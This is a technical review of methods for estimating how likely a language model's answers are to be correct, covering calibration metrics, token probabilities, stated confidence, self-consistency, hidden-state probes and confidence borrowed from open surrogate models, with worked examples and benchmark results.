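# Estimating a language model's uncertainty from the outputs and internal states of other models

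## What is a confidence estimate, and how is it scored?

A confidence estimate is a number attached to a language model's answer that should be high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong. Language models write fluently whether or not they have the facts, so the wording of an answer is a poor guide to its truth. A hospital or law firm that wants to use these answers needs a way to decide which ones a person should check. Most commercial models return little besides text, so researchers can't look inside them for signs that an answer is wrong. They have therefore tried to get the estimate from a second model whose workings they can inspect.

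Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, illustrate the problem with an invented model that answers one question by choosing at random among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London". If the question was the capital of France and the model is closed, a user who gets "London" sees one word with no hedge, just as they would have with "Paris". A user who asks about the dose of an unfamiliar drug or the outcome of an obscure court case has the same problem, and is less likely to know the answer already.

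The model whose answer may be wrong is the target model. Liu and colleagues write the task as a function of the question $x$ and the target's answer $y$. Let $s(y, y_{\text{true}})$ be a score between 0 and 1 for how well the answer matches a reference answer. A confidence estimate is then a function $g$ such that

$$g(x, y) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\, s(y, y_{\text{true}}) \mid x, y \,\right]$$

If the score can only be 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), the right-hand side is the probability that this answer is right. The function takes both the question and the answer, so "Paris" and "London" should get different numbers. It doesn't take the target's internal states or the reference answer, which nobody has when the question is asked. Any model that can read $x$ and $y$, including one other than the target, could therefore in principle supply the estimate.

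### What an outsider can measure

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, called the token probability, and a sampling rule then picks one token. To compute these probabilities, the model passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, at each position in the text. People can't interpret these vectors by looking at them, but researchers can collect the hidden states for many answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a probe (often logistic regression), to predict the mark from the vector.

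How much of this an outsider can access depends on who holds the weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) also require an open-weight model to come with a description of the architecture and enough code to run it on any input and obtain its full probability distribution. The company behind a closed-weight model keeps the weights and hidden states private, so outsiders can access only the model's outputs.

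Liu and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. White-box access lets an outsider read the hidden states and look up the probability of any text, including text the model did not write. Grey-box access gives token probabilities but no hidden states. Black-box access gives only the text the model writes, but an outsider can still estimate the model's uncertainty by asking it how sure it is, or by asking the same question ten times and counting how often the answer changes.

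Michaelov and colleagues point out that a company may have added other parts to a closed language model, such as hidden instructions, filters, web search and unseen reasoning steps, so an estimate for a closed model is an estimate for the whole product. The product can also change. They cite a test of telling prime numbers from other numbers, given to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023 and again, after updates, in June. Performance changed by as much as 60%, so an estimator fitted to the March answers could have been badly off by June.

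Closed providers expose less in 2026 than they did a year earlier. Google is the clearest case. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced token probabilities, returned as logarithms called "logprobs", for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform. Users then reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests which had worked the day before now failed. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, and a reply described it as intended behavior for all the 3.X models. According to xAI's *Inference API*, Grok 4.20 and newer models do not support logprobs either, and the service ignores requests for them without returning an error.

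OpenAI still offers token probabilities for some models. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes how a developer can get the log probability of each token in the reply and of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop these requests unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack it and so provide no token probabilities. At that setting, the probabilities are for an answer the model gave without reasoning first, which may well be different from and worse than the one a user would normally see.

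Anthropic runs an interface for code written for OpenAI's service. *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the token-probability settings among those the interface ignores. The interface also returns only one reply per request, where OpenAI allows up to 128, so anyone who wants ten samples must send ten requests. Sampling has also become harder to control in some Google models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the temperature setting, which controls how random the sampling is.

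Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that provides its hidden states. They also know of none since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now several years old, that gives the full distribution over tokens or the probability of a token the user chooses. In the opening example, even a user who gets the 20 most likely tokens from OpenAI could learn the probability of "Paris" only if it was one of them.

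### Why a probability over words is not a probability of being right

Suppose all this access were available, and the model in the opening example gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The low probability would be a useful warning to the user who got "London". But replies that mean Paris have a total probability of 0.9, and the user who got "Paris" would see only 0.5, because the model's uncertainty is mostly about wording.

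Length makes this worse. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Multiplying token probabilities of 0.95 each gives about 0.36 for a 20-token answer and under 0.01 for a 100-token answer. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of the probability that the answer is true. Averaging over the tokens removes the effect of length, but the result is no longer the probability of any event.

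The probability a model gives an answer can also overstate how likely that answer is to be correct. A model trained on text in which many people take Sydney for the capital of Australia might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.95. That number would be reasonable as a prediction of text, but it wouldn't warn a reader that the answer is wrong.

A spread of probability is also hard to interpret because it can have two different causes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that more or better training could supply. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself. Asked for a prime number between 10 and 20, a model might put 0.25 on each of 11, 13, 17 and 19, all of which are right. Asked when the constitution was adopted, with no country named, even a model with perfect knowledge would have to spread its probability over many dates. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation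 Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also treat data and model as separate sources of uncertainty.

The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. Epistemic uncertainty is a reason to check the answer. If the question is ambiguous, it makes more sense to ask the user what they meant, and if it has several good answers, there is nothing to do. A raw token probability doesn't distinguish these cases, so 0.25 on "13" looks the same as 0.25 on a guessed date of birth. Counting how often the answer changes when the question is repeated has the same defect. The two kinds are also harder to separate in practice than the definitions suggest, since a question that seems ambiguous to one reader may have an obvious intended meaning to another.

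Multiple-choice questions avoid much of this. Each question has one right letter, and a letter is usually a single token, so the probability the model assigns to a letter is at least a reasonable candidate for the probability that the answer is right. Liu and colleagues observe that most earlier work on language models' uncertainty kept to tasks of this kind, in which the output is one token from a fixed set. Free-form answers are closer to how people use these systems, but they are harder to score. Even with multiple-choice questions, someone has to test whether answers given a probability of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

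### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence estimates are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 70% of answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right. Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, and it depends only on the order of the estimates. A company needs calibration if it wants to send every answer with more than a 5% chance of error to a human, but it needs only discrimination if it wants a human to check the 100 answers most likely to be wrong each day.

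Confidence scores can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse. For example, halving every score changes the calibration but not the ranking. Bad calibration is usually easier to fix. With enough marked answers, one can replace each raw score with the share of answers near that score that were correct, though this won't fix a bad ranking. Liu and colleagues note that a step like this can follow their own method.

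Four measures are in common use. Each of $n$ answers has a confidence $c_i$ and a label $z_i$, which is 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. For example, a set of five answers might have three right answers with confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers with confidences 0.9 and 0.3. The accuracy is 3 out of 5, or 0.60.

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

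$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0} \sum_{i:\, z_i = 1} \;\; \sum_{j:\, z_j = 0} \left( \mathbf{1}\{c_i > c_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbf{1}\{c_i = c_j\} \right)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. (The name "area under the receiver operating characteristic" comes from an equivalent definition, the area under a curve of true positives against false positives.) Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has three right answers and two wrong ones, so there are six pairs. All three right answers have higher confidence than the wrong one at 0.3. Compared with the wrong one at 0.9, one right answer ties, which counts as half, and the other two are lower. The total is 3.5 out of 6, or 0.58.

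The coverage-accuracy area also depends only on the ranking of the answers, but it mixes in accuracy. Imagine a system that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions that it does answer, starting with the most confident. If $A_k$ is the accuracy on the $k$ most confident answers, the area is the average over every possible $k$:

$$\text{Coverage-accuracy area} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} A_k$$

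In the example, two answers tie for the highest confidence at 0.9, one right and one wrong, so $A_1$ averages 0.5. $A_2$ to $A_5$ are 0.5, 0.667, 0.75 and 0.6, and the mean of all five is 0.60. To two decimals, that equals the plain accuracy, which is also what random confidences would give. The wrong answer at 0.9 cancels nearly all the benefit of ranking the other answers correctly.

The order of tied answers can change the area substantially. If the right answer at 0.9 came first, the area would be 0.70, and if the wrong one did, it would be 0.50. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, had many ties because GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave a confidence of 0.9 on half of their questions. They added a tiny amount of random noise to break the ties and took the expected result, which amounts to the averaging above.

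The expected calibration error, or ECE, looks only at calibration. One sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and takes the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the size of the group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n} \, \left\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \right\rvert$$

With one group for each distinct value, the two answers at 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.5 and a gap of 0.4. The gaps for the others are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The average gap, weighted by group size, is 1.7 divided by 5, which gives an ECE of 0.34. This result depends heavily on the grouping. With all five answers in one group, the average confidence is 0.70 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE is 0.10. Both are calculated correctly, but the first is too high because a group of one answer can only have an accuracy of 0 or 1, and the second is too low because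 overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. Comparing ECEs from studies that grouped their answers differently can therefore be misleading.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - z_i)^2$$

For the five answers, the squares are 0.01, 0.81, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.09, and their mean is 0.222. Most of that comes from the one confident mistake. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. When answers with the same confidence are grouped, it equals a calibration term, minus a discrimination term for how far the groups differ in accuracy, plus $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the overall accuracy. In the example, this is 0.122 − 0.140 + 0.240 = 0.222.

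It is easy to do perfectly on calibration without learning anything about individual answers. As Shrivastava and colleagues point out, one need only report the average accuracy every time. Doing so here, with 0.6 for each of the five answers, gives these results:

| Measure | The five confidences | 0.6 every time |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Coverage-accuracy area (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
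| ECE (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.222 | 0.240 |

The constant has the lowest ECE but is useless for deciding which answers to check. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence for a method, and Shrivastava and colleagues put ECE in an appendix for roughly this reason.

The coverage-accuracy area has a different problem, which is that it rises with the target model's accuracy. A target that is right 90% of the time gets an area of 0.90 from random confidences. Suppose another target is right 50% of the time and has a perfect ranking, with every right answer above every wrong one. Its accuracy is 1 up to a coverage of 0.5 and then falls as 0.5 divided by the coverage. With many questions, the area for a perfect ranking is $a(1 - \ln a)$, where $a$ is the target's accuracy on all the questions. For $a = 0.5$ this is about 0.85, which is less than the more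 accurate target gets from random confidences.

Shrivastava and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. Over 12 sets of questions, the area was 80.5% for the confidence that GPT-4 gave in words and 73.1% for the token probabilities of Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The order reversed on AUROC, with 65.0% for GPT-4 and 73.8% for Llama 2. GPT-4 had the larger area because it was right more often (73.5% against 58.8%), although Llama 2's probabilities were clearly better at separating its own right answers from its wrong ones.

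The area is still a fair way to compare two methods on the same answers from the same target, because accuracy is then the same for both, but it cannot be used to compare the quality of confidence between targets. The Brier score has a milder version of this problem because of its $a(1-a)$ term. AUROC does not rise automatically with accuracy, but it depends on which questions a target gets wrong and how easy those errors are to spot.

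Papers use "AUC", for "area under the curve", for both of these measures. Shrivastava and colleagues use it for the coverage-accuracy area, while many others use it for AUROC. A reader who took GPT-4's 80.5% for an AUROC would think that its stated confidence was good, when its AUROC was not very far above guessing. A random baseline scores 0.5 on AUROC whatever the target, but its coverage-accuracy area equals the target's accuracy, so readers can use the baseline's score to tell which measure a paper reports. All four measures also take the right-or-wrong labels as given, so biased labels can make any of them misleading, as can a missing baseline.

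### Where the number can come from

Apart from the target's own token probabilities, where a provider still returns them, a confidence signal can come from six main sources. Three involve only the target. The first is stated confidence, a number or phrase the target gives for how sure it is. The second is self-consistency, which is how often the target gives the same answer when sampled several times. The third is a probe on the target's hidden states.

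The other three use additional models. A surrogate is an open model that answers the question itself, and researchers use its confidence in its own answer as the confidence estimate for the target's answer. A reader model is an open model that receives the question and the target's answer, and researchers measure its probabilities or hidden states. Either kind of signal can also be an input to a correctness predictor, a model trained on past questions, answers and right-or-wrong labels to estimate the probability that a new answer is correct. Finally, researchers can ask several models the question and check whether they agree.

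| Source of the signal | What one measures | What one needs from the target |
|---|---|---|
| The target's words | Stated confidence | Text |
| The target's samples | Self-consistency | Text from repeated requests |
| The target's hidden states | Output of a probe | Open weights, and past answers with labels |
| A second model's probabilities | A surrogate's confidence in its own answer, or a reader model's probabilities for the target's answer | Text |
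| A second model's hidden states | Output of a probe on a reader model | Text, and past answers with labels |
| Several models' answers | Agreement or disagreement | Text |

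## How well can a model predict its own errors?

A second model is worth running only if its estimates are better than those available from the target model itself through stated confidence, self-consistency or a probe. Only the company that owns a closed model can use a probe on it, but results on open models give an idea of how well a probe would work.

### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask for it along with the answer. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) told models to answer with a letter from A to D and give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options.

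One can also send the finished answer back in a new request and ask for the probability that it is true. If the provider returns token probabilities, the model doesn't even need to write a number. In the version that Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, describe, the model reads the question and answer followed by "True/False:", and the confidence is

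$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested the first approach on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that models can't train on them. Fifty are spatial puzzles, fifty are calculations with several steps, and fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The other fifty are about things a model has no way of knowing, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Fifteen closed models answered every question three times. A human volunteer with internet access answered each question once, with a minute for each.

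| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score for a constant | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.078 |
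| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The constant column is $a(1-a)$, the Brier score for always reporting one's average accuracy $a$. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score, but Claude's is 0.079 better than its constant and Gemini's is only 0.040 better. Gemini did well partly because it was right more often, while Claude's confidence carried more information about which answers were wrong. The human tester had the largest improvement over the constant, at 0.103.

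Two models have slightly lower Brier scores than the tester, but a gap of 0.002 means little when there was only one volunteer and the models' own scores varied by about 0.01 between runs. (There is also a small puzzle in the tester's results. The accuracies for the four kinds of question average 66%, which doesn't match the overall figure of 70.5%.)

Other models did much worse. Five of the 15 scored above 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always reporting 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reported confidence either near 25% or above 80% for nearly all its answers, and would have scored better by reporting the same number every time. So a recent model's stated confidence may not be useful even if that of another model from the same company is.

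The mix of questions probably inflates the better models' scores. A model can get much of its score by distinguishing easy questions, such as arithmetic, which it nearly always gets right, from hard ones, such as those about a kiosk it has never seen. In practice, a user's questions rarely differ so obviously in difficulty.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on a task closer to office work. Each model used software tools to search a folder of invented financial documents and answered 41 questions by combining facts from several documents. It answered each question three times with only the relevant documents in the folder and three times with many irrelevant ones added, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer.

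With only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave a confidence of 90 or more on all 123 answers. Its average confidence was 98.5, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. With the full folder, its answers at 90 or more had an average confidence of 98.4, and 81.4% were right. The confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 matched its accuracy much more closely. Its answers at 90 or more had an average confidence of 94.5 with the relevant documents, and 94.8% were right. With the full folder, their average confidence was 93.5, and 88.9% were right. Fable 5 also gave lower confidence scores when it had the full folder. It was right on one of the six answers it scored below 60 and on all five it scored between 60 and 79, but these groups are too small to show much.

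Some of GPT-5.6-sol's apparent overconfidence comes from the grading. The grading program checked whether the model's answer contained the reference answer, so it marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". When the model was confident in those answers, the grading made it look overconfident. When Sánchez accepted equivalent formats, 46 of about 1,470 answers across the six models changed from wrong to right. That is about 3%, too few to close a 16-point gap unless most of them were GPT-5.6-sol's.

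A looser automatic regrading made a bigger difference. With the full folder, the six models had a confidence of 80 or more in 72% of their wrong answers under the original grading and in about 50% under the regrading.

Results on trivia look far better. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, drew 100 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions with short answers, and dropped one whose answer is disputed. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, with ECEs of 0.029 and 0.048. If these figures held in general, a second model could improve little on a model's own stated confidence.

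DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight. Moving one of DeepSeek's errors from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower its AUROC by 0.11. The AUROC also depends heavily on which answers are labeled as errors. Automatic grading put the accuracies at 86% and 88%, and Meyer and colleagues raised them to about 91% and 92% after checking by hand the answers marked wrong. They did not check the answers marked right, so some of those may be wrong.

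Meyer and colleagues also kept the answers fixed and asked the models for their confidence again in different words. The confidence changed by an average of 0.043 to 0.084, depending on the model and the wording, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A company that sends every answer below 0.8 to a human would therefore check somewhat different answers depending on how it phrased the request.

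Better prompts can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) asked models to judge texts and report their confidence in each judgment. Warning Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had been overconfident, and making it reason before deciding, cut its calibration error on fact-checking tasks from 8.9% to 3.8%. The fullest version of these instructions, which also told models to argue both sides, made older models less accurate. On the newest GPT models that still returned token probabilities, Hsiao found that stated confidence was more robust than those probabilities for subjective judgments. Earlier research had mostly favored token probabilities.

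### Why easy and hard questions give such different results

Stated confidence usually doesn't fall enough when the questions get harder. Sánchez also gave most of the models a short quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol looked almost perfectly calibrated on the quiz, with an average confidence of 97.9 and 97.1% of answers right. On the document questions, its confidence was about the same, but its accuracy was 14 points lower. Fable 5 was underconfident on the quiz, with an average confidence of 89.3 and 97.1% of answers right.

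A model's stated confidence can also be less well calibrated on harder factual questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3-14B on several sets of factual questions. On TriviaQA, the model was right 73% of the time, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.178. On SimpleQA-Verified, which asks for much more obscure facts, it was right 7% of the time, and the ECE was 0.661.

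Errors may also be harder to rank on long tasks. A model that has never come across the answer to a trivia question may well have some sign of this, such as several names that seem about equally likely. But a model that answers from an outdated version of a contract can be just as confident as if it had found the right one. This explanation is a guess, because Sánchez's experiment doesn't separate failures to find a document from mistakes in reading it.

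How well a model predicts its own errors also depends on whether it is asked before or after answering. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence at both points. Before answering, their confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.61 on factual questions and on mathematics, and 0.73 on logic. Asking afterwards helped most in mathematics, presumably because working through a problem can reveal that it is harder than it looked.

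### Asking the same question several times

Self-consistency needs no judgment from the model about itself. One takes the target's answer $y$, samples $K$ more answers to the same question, and counts how many match:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{\text{sample } k \text{ matches } y\}$$

Matching is trivial for letters on a multiple-choice test, but free-form answers can say the same thing in different words. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a measure called semantic entropy to deal with this. It has three steps:

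1. Sample several answers. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A small language model reads two answers, each together with the question, and decides whether the first implies the second and whether the second implies the first. The answers go into the same group only if both hold. Compared with labels that Kuhn and colleagues assigned by hand, this was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA.
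3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$, and take the entropy of the totals:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

The entropy is zero if every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the probability spreads over more meanings. In the earlier example of "Paris" (0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1), the entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. If the provider doesn't return token probabilities, the share of samples in each group can replace them. Nine answers meaning Paris and one meaning London also give 0.33.

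This number describes the question, whichever answer the user received. A user who got "London" would see the same reassuring 0.33 as one who got "Paris". To score a particular answer, one can use the probability of its group, which is 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London. Kapoor and colleagues did this when they used the method as a baseline, with ten samples per question.

Ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one answer. Their agreement also depends on the temperature. At zero, the samples are normally identical, so their agreement gives no information. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature of a forecasting model in steps from 0.2 to about 1.6. Agreement among its answers fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed at about 37%. An agreement of 66% therefore doesn't mean a 66% chance of being right, and converting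 agreement into a probability requires calibrating it at a fixed temperature. Meyer and colleagues could not do this for Claude Sonnet 5 because they could not set its temperature.

A bigger problem is that a model can repeat the same error in every sample. If it answers "Sydney" every time it is asked for the capital of Australia, the agreement is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0, just as they would be if it always gave the correct answer. Taking more samples doesn't help, because it only measures more precisely how often the model answers "Sydney".

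Meyer and colleagues sampled three more answers to each trivia question, and all three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Agreement with the original answer had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Claude, far below the AUROC of stated confidence on the same answers. Three samples allow only four possible agreement scores, so there were many ties, and more samples would probably have narrowed the gap. Averaging agreement with stated confidence raised the AUROC for DeepSeek and lowered it for Claude, but neither change was statistically reliable.

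### Probes on the target's own hidden states

Researchers usually fit a probe to labeled answers as a logistic regression on the hidden state $h$ at one layer and one position in the text. It has one weight for each number in the hidden state plus a constant:

$$p(\text{right} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Once they have $w$ and $b$, scoring a new answer costs almost nothing beyond producing it. The target itself doesn't change.

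Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that prompts alone gave poorly calibrated confidence in open models from the Llama and Mistral families, and that calibration did not improve as the models became more accurate. They then trained a small neural network on the last layer's hidden states. It beat the simpler methods on multiple-choice questions but fell short on open-ended ones. To do well on those, they had to fine-tune the model with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the methods that needed no training.

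More recent probes have done better without any fine-tuning. Xi and colleagues tested several positions and settled on the last token before the answer, after the model has finished its written reasoning. They trained probes on answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions, with labels from a larger language model whose grading they checked by hand on 700 examples. The best layers were about 60% to 65% of the way through the network, and performance on new question sets got worse toward the final layers. This may be one reason why Kapoor and colleagues, who used the last layer, had less success. For Qwen3-14B, Xi and colleagues chose layer 24 of 40 and compared the probe with the model's stated confidence:

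| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe's training data included no examples from the last three sets. The probe also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.812 on EntityQuestions and 0.826 against 0.705 on NQ-open. A second model, Ministral-3-8B, gave similar results.

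This comparison slightly favors the probe, which was trained on thousands of labeled answers, while the stated confidence used none. Xi and colleagues therefore also used TriviaQA answers to adjust the stated confidence to match observed accuracy. On TriviaQA, the adjusted confidence had an ECE of 0.013, which removed the probe's advantage. On the other three sets, its average ECE was still 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe. So labels explain the difference on familiar questions, but the probe's calibration carried over much better to new ones.

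The probe is worse at judging individual answers than these figures suggest. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, its AUROC fell to about 0.65. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was hardly better than taking the most common answer. The probe seems mainly to detect whether the model can answer the question. This still helps someone decide whether to check a single answer, but another model might detect much of this from the question alone.

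Probes don't solve the problem of repeated errors either. In a multiple-choice experiment, Xi and colleagues put the options in four different orders. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave it an average probability of 0.67.

A company could give users some of the benefit of a probe without revealing any hidden states, by training the model to state better-calibrated confidence in its answers. Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence numbers in a model's own answers with the probe's scores, then fine-tuned the model's base version on the edited answers. For Qwen3-14B, this lowered the average ECE of stated confidence on the three new sets from 0.542 to 0.113.

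The results on forecasting are more mixed. Sarfati and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model trained to predict news events from recent articles. Their probe estimated whether a forecast would prove right by combining hidden states from many positions at layer 21 of 36, late in the written reasoning. The probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model gave a confidence of about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time.

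But the probe and stated confidence ranked forecasts equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, so the probe would not have helped someone who only wanted to pick out the least reliable forecasts. Adjusting the stated confidence with past results might also have removed much of the difference in calibration, but Sarfati and colleagues report no such test for this model. They did make the adjustment in a mathematics experiment, using a model trained to state calibrated confidence. The adjusted confidence had the lower ECE in that experiment, 0.125 against 0.143, while the probe was better at ranking.

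The probe had a clearer advantage with two general-purpose models on the forecasting questions. Its AUROC was 0.783 for GLM-4.5-Air, against 0.691 for stated confidence, and 0.768 against 0.669 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Some of the advantage came from cases where the model had already written its answer or a probability partway through its reasoning. Without those cases, the advantage in ranking remained for GLM-4.5-Air but was no longer statistically clear for GLM-4.7-Flash.

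Kale's results also favor probes. Across five open models, the best probe applied after the model answered had a higher AUROC than the model's stated confidence, by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.15 on logic and 0.07 on mathematics. Probes on middle layers again worked best.

### Probes and token probabilities

Most of these comparisons are with stated confidence, but anyone who can read a model's hidden states can read its token probabilities too. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared probes with the probability of the answer, adjusted for its length. They used 500 TriviaQA questions and seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. The probe was slightly better for the two smallest models, but token probability was better for all five with 410 million parameters or more. For Pythia-6.9B the AUROC was 0.761 for token probability and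 0.660 for the probe, and for Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.752 and 0.671. (The abstract gives a larger gap for Pythia, 0.157, than the 0.101 in the detailed results.)

This seems to contradict Xi and colleagues, who found that the average probability of Qwen3-14B's answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.636 on TriviaQA, well below the 0.825 for its stated confidence. The results probably differ because Qwen3-14B reasons in writing before it answers. Its reasoning often already contains the answer, so the answer tokens get a high probability whether or not they are right. The models that Roy and colleagues tested answered directly, so their token probabilities could still reflect uncertainty about the answer.

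Roy and colleagues also trained their probes on only 400 questions at a time, compared with 10,000 for Xi and colleagues, and gave them only the first few positions of the response. Their probes might have done as well with more labels. But for a model that answers without reasoning, token probability needs no labels or extra computation, so a probe that hasn't been compared with it may not be worth building.

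## Can a closed model borrow an open model's confidence?

A customer of a closed model can't train a probe on it and often can't read its token probabilities. In November 2023, Shrivastava and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the confidence of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, neither of which returned probabilities at the time. They kept the closed model's answer but took the confidence from Llama 2 70B, an open model that answered the same question. Many later methods that use a second model refine this one.

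For a question $x$, the user receives

$$y(x) = y_{\text{GPT-4}}(x), \qquad C(x) = C_{\text{Llama 2}}(x)$$

where $C_{\text{Llama 2}}$ is the probability that Llama 2 gives to the answer it picks itself. Llama 2 never reads GPT-4's answer, and the two don't need to agree. If GPT-4 picks B and Llama 2 picks C with a probability of 0.7, the user gets B with a confidence of 0.7.

### How well it worked for GPT-4

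Shrivastava and colleagues used 12 sets of multiple-choice questions, including TruthfulQA (which targets popular misconceptions), CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA and MedQA (medical exam questions). The other eight were subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and ranged from abstract algebra to US foreign policy. The researchers sampled 250 questions from each set, or used the whole set if it was smaller. The five target models were GPT-4, Claude v1.3, GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003, and Llama 2 itself.

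To give stated confidence a fair chance, they tried 24 prompts. Some asked for a number, some for a phrase such as "very sure", and some let the model reason about its confidence first. The choice of prompt made very little difference, so they used one prompt throughout. The results for GPT-4, averaged over the 12 sets, were:

| Source of the confidence | Coverage-accuracy area | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
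| Random numbers | 73.5% | 0.500 |
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.646 |
| Llama 2's confidence in its own answer | 82.1% | 0.657 |
| Mixture of the two | 83.4% | 0.699 |
| Self-consistency (five samples from GPT-4) | 82.8% | 0.719 |
| Mixture of self-consistency and Llama 2 | 84.6% | 0.741 |

The self-consistency method here is a hybrid, which samples answers together with stated confidences and combines them.

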